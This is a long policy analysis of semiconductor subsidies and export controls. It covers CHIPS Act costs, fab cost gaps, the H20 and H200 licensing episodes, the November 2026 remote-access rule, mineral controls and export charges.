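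Wu and Liu put the federal cost at about $550,000 per job for grants alone and close to $1 million with tax credits, compared with $22,000 to $125,000 in studies of ordinary economic stimulus. Their estimate is rough. The $14.5 billion of grants appears to include all of Intel's award, part of which was for Ohio, Oregon and New Mexico, and the tax credits are calculated at 35%, although the fabs already producing opened while the rate was 25%. More importantly, they estimate the effect of the investment whether or not the subsidies caused it. If half the investment would have happened without subsidies, the cost per additional job is twice as high.

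Jobs are a poor measure of a programme meant to secure the supply of chips. Chipmakers spend about $100,000 per employee each year on buildings and equipment, six times the average for American manufacturing, so even a very successful fab employs few people. Neither study estimates how much chip capacity the CHIPS Act added. Goldberg argues that judging the programme properly requires data from individual companies on which chips the new fabs make and at what cost.

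### How much more an American fab costs

If building in the United States costs only slightly more than in East Asia, a modest subsidy should be enough to change where a company builds. Published estimates of the cost gap range from 5% to several hundred per cent, mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | American cost above East Asian cost |
|---|---|---|
| Miao (2024) | Building capacity, before government incentives | 7.5% |
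| TechInsights (2025) | Processing a wafer at TSMC in Arizona and Taiwan | Under 10% |
| AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su (2025) | What AMD pays for chips from the two places | 5% to 20% |
| Boston Consulting Group and the industry association (2020) | Building a fab and running it for ten years, after incentives | About 30% |
| TSMC's founder, Morris Chang (2022) | Making chips | 50% |
| TSMC's finance chief (2023) | Constructing the building | Up to 400% |

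The highest figure overstates the difference in a fab's annual cost, because machines cost about the same everywhere and wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings. Suppose a $20 billion fab in Taiwan includes a $2 billion building. If construction costs four times as much in Arizona, the building costs $8 billion and the fab $26 billion, or 30% more. But if the company spreads the building's cost over 20 years and the machines' cost over five, the annual charge rises only about 8%, from $3.7 billion to $4.0 billion.

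Government incentives explain much of the difference between Miao's 7.5% and the Boston Consulting Group's 30%. Miao estimates costs before subsidies, while the Boston Consulting Group compares what companies pay after them. The Group attributes 40% to 70% of its 30% gap to more generous support abroad, so without that support the gap would shrink to between 9% and 18%. The remaining difference comes partly from wages and other running costs over ten years, which Miao leaves out.

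Whether the American tax credit covers the extra cost of a domestic fab depends on which estimate of the cost gap is used. Allowing for the usual wait, the credit is worth about 28% of a fab's cost, or $5.6 billion on a $20 billion fab. Miao's gap would add $1.5 billion to the cost of building it, so the credit would cover the extra cost nearly four times over. If the fab also cost $20 billion to run for ten years, a 30% gap on the $40 billion total would be $12 billion, and the credit would cover less than half of that. Supporters of the credit can reasonably use the larger figure to explain where companies build. But that figure partly reflects other governments' subsidies, so a country that pays to close the gap is matching its rivals' subsidies as well as offsetting higher costs.

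TSMC's first Arizona fab earns profits of nearly half its revenue, which suggests that the cost gap is manageable while chips are scarce. But those profits depend on subsidies and on how TSMC divides research costs among its plants. The fab may look much less competitive if a slump lowers chip prices.

### Europe's target and the Magdeburg fabs

The European Union set a much more specific goal than the United States, to make 20% of the world's chips by value in 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, called this very unlikely. It cited the European Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030. The Commission controlled just €4.5 billion of the €86 billion it expected governments and companies to spend under the plan. By comparison, the world's largest chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for investment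 between 2020 and 2023.

The target was also harder than it sounds, because if the world market doubles by 2030, Europe has to quadruple its output to double its share. In that case, an 11.7% share would still mean making about 2.4 times as much as in 2022, so Europe could add a lot of capacity and still miss the target badly. The forecast does not show how much of that growth the subsidies would cause.

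The auditors warned that Europe depended on a few large projects, so a single cancellation could affect the whole industry. Three months later, Intel cancelled its two fabs in Magdeburg, which were to cost €30 billion. Germany had offered to pay about a third, a rate close to the American credit, but Intel was losing money and had too few customers. Intel may regret the decision, since it cancelled plants in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). The much smaller TSMC-led plant in Dresden is going ahead and should start production in 2027.

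### Japan's quick success and China's mixed record

TSMC's first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto, began volume production in December 2024, about two years and eight months after construction started in April 2022. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock, and the plant makes simpler chips, at 28 to 12 nanometres. The Japanese government's grant covered up to about 40% of the cost.

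Japan's subsidy for TSMC's first plant there probably added capacity that mostly would not have been built otherwise. Japan had no foundry making logic chips as advanced as the plant's, and TSMC had given little sign of wanting to build one there before the government offered support. Sony and the car-parts maker Denso also took stakes in the plant and wanted its chips, so the subsidy went to a project with customers. TSMC planned to start building a second plant in early 2025 but began that October, and has since decided to make more advanced chips there than it first intended.

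China has added far more capacity than Japan or Europe, mostly in older types of chip. In early 2024 TrendForce projected that China's share of world foundry capacity at 28 nanometres and above would rise from 31% in 2023 to 39% in 2027. Much of the new capacity would probably not have been built without public support, because private investors were unlikely to finance so many fabs with such low expected profits. But extra capacity is worth less when it leads to a glut. Foundries everywhere have had to cut prices for older chips in weak years, and some Chinese fabs rely on local governments to cover their losses.

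Studies that look only at surviving companies understate the cost of China's policy because they leave out the money spent on failed projects. If a government gives equal sums to three projects and one fails, it has spent 50% more per working fab than it gave to each project. In October 2020 the Chinese state magazine *Outlook* counted six chip projects, each worth at least 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), that had stalled in little more than a year. One was Hongxin, the Wuhan foundry that never finished its fab.

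### Whether foreign technology matters as much as money

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that technology from abroad has been as crucial to chip industries as state support. They think China has struggled to reach the most advanced nodes because it had worse access to that technology than Taiwan and South Korea, which were American allies. In *Taiwan, South Korea's model industrial policy*, Goldberg (2024) applies the idea to TSMC's Arizona plant, arguing that it could succeed where a new company would fail, because the plant draws on what TSMC already knows.

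The record of supported fabs mostly suggests that public money adds capacity when a fab can get working technology. In both Arizona and Kumamoto, TSMC brought a process it had already used for years in Taiwan. Hongxin had local government money, an ASML machine and a former TSMC executive in charge, but no company would supply it with a working process. CXMT, now China's largest DRAM maker, also started with existing technology, using designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German company. Its case shows that a country can sometimes buy technology without a willing partner.

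A foreign partner does not guarantee new capacity, however. In 2017 the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to build a fab in Chengdu with the city government, which paid for much of the construction. The company never began production and closed the business in 2020, after demand fell short and it changed its strategy. Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas had public money and their own technology, but both delayed their fabs for lack of customers.

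These cases are consistent with the claim that a newcomer needs technology, money and orders, and that more of one does little to replace another. They cannot show that technology matters exactly as much as money, because foreign companies choose partners that already have funding, skilled workers and likely customers. Their presence is therefore partly a sign that a project was already promising.

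Japan's Rapidus will be a harder test of public support than TSMC's Kumamoto plant. Rapidus has large sums of public money and a 2-nanometre process developed by IBM, which does not mass-produce chips. It made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aims to start mass production in 2027. Unlike TSMC's plants abroad, it has no parent company that already makes the same chips in volume, and it still has to win most of its customers.

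## Restrictions on selling chips, equipment and computing abroad

An export control requires a company to get government permission, called an export licence, before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or buyers. The support measures described so far change what a chip costs or who buys it at home, whereas an export control can stop a foreign buyer from getting a product at any price.

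Export controls differ from sanctions, tariffs and limits on outbound investment. An export control can, for example, stop an American company from shipping an etching machine to a Chinese fab without a licence. If the US Treasury put full sanctions on the fab's owner, Americans would be barred from almost all dealings with that owner, including selling it office chairs. A tariff still allows trade for anyone willing to pay it. A limit on outbound investment can stop an American fund from buying shares in the Chinese fab, even though no machine leaves the country.

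The Entity List is an export control, although it names organisations as a sanctions list does. Suppliers need a licence to provide a company on the list with goods or technology covered by US export rules, but an American bank may lend to that company unless another rule forbids it.

"Export" also has a broad legal meaning. An engineer exports a controlled chip design by emailing it to Shanghai or by showing it to a Chinese colleague in California.

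### One sale through the American system

Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell 500 H200s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and they have never been in the United States. The distributor still has to answer four questions under American rules.

1. Is the item controlled? BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes a list of controlled items with technical limits. The H200 is far above the limits for AI chips, while an ordinary laptop processor is below them.
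2. Is the destination restricted? Until November 2026 most Malaysian companies could in practice buy H200s without a licence. They now need one unless their ultimate parent company is American.
3. Who is the buyer? The distributor checks the Entity List and finds out where the buyer's parent has its headquarters. Since November 2023 a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for advanced AI chips wherever it is located, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.
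4. Does American technology bring a foreign-made product under US rules? The foreign direct product rule covers certain items that companies make abroad with American software, technology or equipment. Nvidia designs the H200 with American software and TSMC makes it with American machines, so the rule applies.

The distributor therefore needs a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. For most AI chips going to companies with Chinese parents, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant has to show why BIS should make an exception. Under the milder "case-by-case" policy, officials start with no presumption.

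The foreign direct product rule matters most for products that American companies no longer make. In 2020 BIS used a version of it to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. An ordinary ban on American exports would have had little effect on those orders because the chips went from Taiwan to China.

The same limits apply to Macau and to about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. China is by far the most important market among them.

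### How chips came to sit just below the limits

Under BIS's first broad rule on AI chips, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two limits. These were a processing performance of 4,800, on the scale also used in the American chip tariff, and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia cut the chip's data exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing performance unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100 and called it the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

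BIS closed this gap a year later, in one of three rules that National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* describes. The rule dropped the connection speed criterion and added one for performance density, which is processing performance divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without a density test, a designer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and joined them in a package. A chip now faced the strictest control if its processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip's performance density was at least 5.92. Milder controls began at 2,400 for most data-centre chips.

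| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Controlled in October 2022? | Controlled from late 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new export limits, and its performance was about 1% below the lowest limit. It could do only 15% as many calculations per second as the H100, but its memory was faster. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so the H20 was good for that work but poor for training.

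In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, which left the company with billions of dollars of stock it could not sell. The government changed its mind that summer. Engineers can design chips right up to a published limit, but the episode shows that when sales depend on officials' judgement instead, a company can't know whether it will be able to sell a chip by the time it has made it.

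### A worldwide quota that never applied

By late 2024, U.S. officials worried more about who could buy chips for Chinese companies than about which chips those companies could buy themselves. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. The United States' closest allies could buy chips almost freely, China and the other embargoed countries could buy almost none, and every other country had a quota.

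The quota was 790 million units of processing performance per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double it. India's public computing programme alone now has more than 38,000 chips, which would have used up most of the basic quota if all of them were as powerful as an H100. Poland and Switzerland were also in the middle tier, and both objected.

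The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to start complying. It negotiated with individual governments instead. That November it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. BIS left the old rule in its regulations for another eighteen months, and some exporters were unsure which parts still applied. In June 2026 it had to confirm that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences everywhere, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

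### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers in return for a payment to the government. This was the largest loosening of the restrictions since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, formalised the change. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, criteria that AMD's MI325X only just meets.

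The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send China 300,000.
- The exports cannot delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American buyers.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
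- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list users from China and seven other places.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must be shipped there before they go to China. It is also limited to buyers inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial. One reason may be that American officials could find it harder to tell those chips apart from the ones other companies buy in Malaysia.

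### 879,868 approvals and few deliveries

Export licences are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish BIS's records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell.

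EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the United States granted the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. ByteDance and Tencent, with their subsidiaries, could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou could buy 75,000 each, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are also on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, though the department added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Unlike the Entity List, this list does not itself create a licence requirement, so the approvals were legal. They are still hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping advanced chips away from China's military.

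The records list every approval as "Approved, not shipped", but their tables date from 11 May, so they don't cover later deliveries. Other evidence suggests that deliveries were small and late. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that shipments were still negligible in July. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

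On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company no longer ships US-approved AI chips to China and that its forecast assumes no such sales. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China's own restrictions are one likely cause. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese officials were letting H200s in only under case-by-case import licences, and wanted most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Chinese buyers therefore faced conflicting pressures from the two governments, because the American case-by-case policy covers only chips that go to mainland China or Macau.

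The American supply conditions, which are hard to meet during the memory shortage, may also have contributed to the halt. Political pressure is a third possibility. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A lack of customers seems less likely, given $2.4 billion of sales in the previous quarter. The rule BIS released the day before Kress spoke doesn't explain the halt by itself, since direct sales to China already needed a licence.

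### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. BIS had allowed this for years. It decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

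The new rule controls the chips themselves and leaves in place the decision not to treat remote use as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with a Chinese parent company. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. Officials will review applications case by case.

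A significant volume means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Sites that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by dividing chips among them.

The limit allows for use by startups and some substantial training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same processing performance as H200s. With 760 chips, that training would take about five months. A newer model would need much more computing, but a company could rent from several unconnected data centres. The rule will therefore slow the largest Chinese users of foreign data centres more than it slows small ones.

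It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for each user. This exception will be hard to police because ByteDance could use the same chips both to recommend videos and to train a language model. The data centre's owner would have to know which job was running to tell whether the exemption applied.

Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers chips sent there likely to be diverted to China. The requirement applies regardless of who will rent the chips. Chips for a Malaysian bank's own data centre need a licence, but chips for an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia do not, as long as the exporter files reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, whether or not officials intended it. The five-country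 list replaces the old rule's quotas for most of the world, and the commerce secretary can add countries to it.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to order from foreign foundries. In 2024, TSMC-made dies ordered by another company turned up in Huawei processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

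News reports give different dates for all this. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) has the rule taking effect in 90 days, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) has it taking effect immediately. Each is right about part of it:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the text for public inspection |
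| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect for new shipments, apart from a 30-day allowance for some already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies to get a licence |

A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which would affect later chip deliveries but not the chips it already has. BIS also makes claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. If courts upheld the claims, some owners could be liable for deals that BIS's published opinions seemed to allow at the time.

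### Controls on chipmaking machines

Limits on chip sales matter less if the buyer can make equivalent chips at home, so the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines. The October 2022 rule required licences for equipment going to Chinese fabs that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or memory chips beyond certain levels. It also barred Americans from helping those fabs without a licence, which affected engineers who service the machines as well as companies that sell them.

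The United States cannot keep chipmaking equipment out of China alone, because some of the makers are foreign, including Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese, and ASML, which is Dutch. If only American companies stopped selling, Chinese fabs could buy many of the same kinds of machine from Japan, and the American companies would lose sales without keeping those machines out of China.

The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019. Whether to restrict the older immersion lithography machines was harder to decide, because a fab can use them for ordinary chips or, by printing each layer several times, for chips at about 7 nanometres. After talks with Washington, the Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines in September 2023. Japan had added 23 types of equipment to its control list that July, and neither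 government named China in its rule.

The three countries' controls still differed. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls on foreign-made machines, added eight categories to its control list and tightened eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). BIS exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it trusted to run similar controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

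This arrangement gives allies a reason to adopt controls, because governments that do so keep authority over their own companies' exports. The drawback for Washington is that the Dutch and Japanese governments decide how strict to be, and for some products they have more to lose from a quarrel with China than the United States does. Washington has a legal basis for overriding them, since ASML's machines contain American parts, but using it would risk the cooperation that makes the controls work, including cooperation on repairs and spare parts for machines already in China.

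The December 2024 rule also covered high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make this memory in South Korea, but under the foreign direct product rule they need an American licence to sell advanced memory stacks to Chinese AI chip designers. Because memory is so scarce, this may be one of the most effective controls, though it attracted much less attention than the limits on Nvidia.

### China's controls on minerals

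China also controls exports of raw materials. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in radar, power chips and optical equipment. China refines nearly all the world's gallium. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States issued its rule on chipmaking machines and memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals are used in the strong magnets in cars, weapons and the motors that position wafers inside chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, and some car plants outside China stopped work within weeks.

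In October 2025 China went further and copied the American approach to foreign-made goods. Under its new rules, a product made anywhere could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A $10 million machine containing $10,000 of these rare earths would have met that threshold, even if a Dutch company were selling it to a Taiwanese one. Officials would have judged applications case by case when the goods were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

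The two governments reached a truce a few weeks later. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with its new rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The exchange suggests that both governments had come to use export controls partly for bargaining. This weakens the usual security argument for the controls, because a government should not give up protection against a real military danger for better terms on minerals.

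Mineral controls are likely to stop working sooner than chip controls. Companies outside China know how to refine gallium and rare earths, and stopped mostly because China did it more cheaply. With subsidies, they could start again in a few years. By contrast, nobody outside ASML knows how to make an extreme ultraviolet machine. But mineral controls can disrupt production faster, because a fab has to stop at once if it runs out of even a cheap material, whereas it can keep using its old machines if it cannot buy new ones.

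### An export control on an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system for AI models in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

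It is unclear what the export was. Sending a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a server in another country would fit the ordinary definition if Anthropic did so. But most customers never receive the weights; they type a question and get an answer from a server. Wiley's lawyers explain that BIS has traditionally held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server without downloading it. An answer could count as controlled technology if it explained how to build a controlled weapon, but that would be a reason to block the answer, not the whole model.

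The AI Diffusion Rule created a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it five months after the Anthropic case. BIS can also act without a public rule by writing to one company and requiring a licence for a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022. This lets officials act within days when they think a product is dangerous. Because export controls are exempt from public notice and comment requirements, officials can also skip the process that would normally test whether the danger is real.

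The best argument for applying export law to AI models is speed. Congress could take years to write a law for them, and in the meantime a model could help foreign attackers break into power grids or banks. But export controls are supposed to separate foreign buyers from domestic ones, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses an export licence for an Nvidia H200 chip that American companies can still buy. A developer that withdraws a model cuts off Americans as well.

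In the 1990s, American companies needed licences to export strong encryption. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in the United States and a version with weaker encryption abroad. Customers had to show that they were in the United States to get the strong version, and many Americans found it easier to download the weak one. An AI company that had to check every user's nationality would face the same problem on a much larger scale, and might be able to comply quickly only by withdrawing its model from everyone.

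## Rules that tie support at home to sales and investment abroad

Some rules both support a domestic industry and restrict foreign business. A government can fund a fab on condition that the company stops expanding in China, charge for permission to export, make chip companies serve domestic customers first, or let a foreign country buy chips in return for investment. Such rules can bring in fabs, revenue or allies, which a plain export ban cannot. They also make it harder to tell what a restriction is meant to achieve, and therefore harder to judge whether it works.

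### What the CHIPS Act guardrails forbid

A company that takes a CHIPS Act award must accept two guardrails on its dealings with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The first limits how much chipmaking capacity it may add in those countries for ten years after the award. The second bars it from doing joint research on sensitive technologies with companies based there, or licensing such technologies to them. The second also applies to companies on the Entity List and to companies elsewhere in which those governments hold at least 25%. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company that breaks the research rule must repay its whole award, and one that breaks the expansion rule may have to.

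| Plant in a listed country | What the company may add over ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing plant, newer chips | 5% more capacity |
| Existing plant, older chips | 10% more capacity |
| New plant, older chips | Any amount, if the plant mainly serves the local market |
| New plant, newer chips | Nothing |

For logic chips, "older" means 28 nanometres and above. A plant that makes newer chips and processes 1.2 million wafers a year could therefore add 60,000 wafers a year, or 5%.

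The guardrails are meant to stop public money from indirectly funding chip capacity in China. A ban on spending the grant itself in China would not be enough, because a company that gets $5 billion for a fab in Texas could spend the $5 billion it saved on a fab in China.

In NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), officials expected the expansion limits to affect fewer than ten companies. The limits don't cover factories that make chipmaking equipment or materials, so a supplier with a CHIPS award can still expand those factories in China.

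Samsung and SK Hynix have the most at stake, since both make a large part of their memory in China. The limit applies to wafers, so either company could stay within it and still produce far more memory by upgrading its process. Export controls restrict such upgrades more tightly. In 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission for the two companies to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants, and said it did not intend to license upgrades. According to The Diplomat (2025), this is more damaging than the guardrails because China's YMTC had reached 8% of world flash memory production and was aiming for 15% by 2026. BIS has since softened its position in some cases, and CEPA's *US Chips and China* reports that TSMC received a licence to send American tools to its Chinese fabs.

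The *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add another condition by barring subsidised companies from buying Chinese chipmaking equipment. Wang and Chang report in *US moves to bar CHIPS Act recipients from purchasing Chinese chipmaking equipment* that the ban would last ten years. It mirrors China's instruction that new fabs buy at least half their machines from Chinese makers. The ban would have little effect on leading-edge American fabs, because China does not make most of the machines they need. It could affect fabs for older chips more, because Chinese tools are closer to being good enough for them.

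### How guardrails could help Chinese foundries

A foreign company that stays out of China leaves its Chinese rivals with less competition. If a war stopped trade and TSMC had an advanced fab in Shanghai, SMIC would have to compete with it for Chinese customers. If the guardrails had kept TSMC out, SMIC would have those customers to itself, so it would gain more from a more advanced process.

Miao simulated this effect with the same model of foundry competition that produced the estimates of the best subsidy. The simulation starts in early 2024, with TSMC and Samsung at 3 nanometres and SMIC two generations behind at 7. The guardrails stop TSMC and Samsung from building any capacity in mainland China. They also raise SMIC's research costs, because less foreign know-how reaches it. SMIC then chooses

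research effort = √(discounted value of moving up a node / cost per unit of research) − 1

or no research if the result is negative. At a 20% risk that trade stops, the guardrails make a move from 7 to 5 nanometres worth 113% more to SMIC. They therefore reduce its research only if they also multiply its research cost by more than 2.13. SMIC normally pays 22% of what the leader pays for the same research, so its cost would have to rise to about 47%. If trade is certain to stop, the cost has to triple, to 66%, before SMIC stops advancing. At low risk, SMIC makes little progress even if the guardrails block no know-how at all.

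Miao did not measure how much know-how the guardrails block, so the simulation cannot show whether they help or hurt SMIC overall. It also compares them with a world in which TSMC and Samsung can build their best fabs in China. American export controls already keep out the machines those fabs need, so removing the guardrails alone would not lead the companies to build them there. The result is more informative about the restrictions as a whole, but the simulation omits Chinese subsidies, which would encourage SMIC's research, and treats the loss of ASML's best machines only as a higher research cost.

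### Charging for permission to export

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20. The government had lifted its block on the H20 in July, but it issued licences only after the companies agreed to pay, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). For the more powerful H200, the government raised its share to 25% and collected it differently.

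| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 15% of revenue from China | 25% of the value declared to US customs |
| When the company pays | After the sale | When the chips enter the United States |
| Legal form | An agreement linked to the licences | A Section 232 import duty |

The legal form matters because the US Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters a fee for a service, but the fee has to match the cost of the service. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value, which had little to do with how much an exporter used the harbour. A 15% share of revenue is vulnerable to the same objection. The law that authorises the export controls also forbids charging for a licence application.

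The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, and that H20s shipped straight from Taiwan to China never left an American state. No court has had to decide the question. In August of that year, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule requiring the payment. The company later sold very few H20s in China.

The H200 charge is a tariff in form. The White House announced it the day after BIS released the new licence policy (Mayer Brown, 2026). The importer owes the duty when the chips arrive for their required testing, but because most domestic uses are exempt, it falls mainly on exports. A court might still accept it, because the importer owes the money before any export. The tariff's purpose would be harder to defend, since Section 232 is for imports that threaten national security, and a chip imported briefly for testing takes no business from an American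 fab. Nvidia is the obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it needs the government's goodwill to get licences.

The sums are large enough to influence officials. The duty on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would have been up to $600 million, depending on the value Nvidia declared to customs. BIS's entire budget for 2024 was about $191 million. If companies had shipped all the chips that BIS approved, at $30,000 each, the duty would have been about $6.6 billion.

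BIS also collects penalties from companies that break its rules. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to China, according to Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. These penalties discourage sales that officials consider dangerous, whereas the 25% charge brings in more money when the government approves more sales.

Like a pollution tax, the charge can be justified if each chip adds a little to China's military strength, because it reduces sales without stopping them. But a Chinese military laboratory may be willing to pay more than a games company, so the charge does not keep chips away from the most dangerous users. Only the checks on buyers can do that, and they would work just as well without the charge.

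There is no good evidence that revenue has driven BIS's decisions. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, a change that brought in no money. ITIF complains that chip companies have no stable policy to plan around, because there have been so many reversals and there is little agreement in Congress.

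### First call for American buyers

A first-call rule makes chip companies offer scarce chips to domestic customers before exporting them. The best-known proposal is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in 2025. It would require chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before exporting advanced AI chips, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). It would also stop them from offering foreign buyers an advantage.

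Supporters say this would protect startups and universities, which can't outbid a large Chinese internet company or order a year ahead. But the proposal sets priority by nationality, so small American buyers would get no priority over large ones. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips, and American cloud companies have ordered 95,000, American startups 5,000 and Chinese companies 30,000. A first-call rule guarantees the startups their 5,000. But if the cloud companies raise their order to 150,000, the rule doesn't put the startups ahead of them. Large cloud companies place most of the American orders, which helps explain why Microsoft backed the bill.

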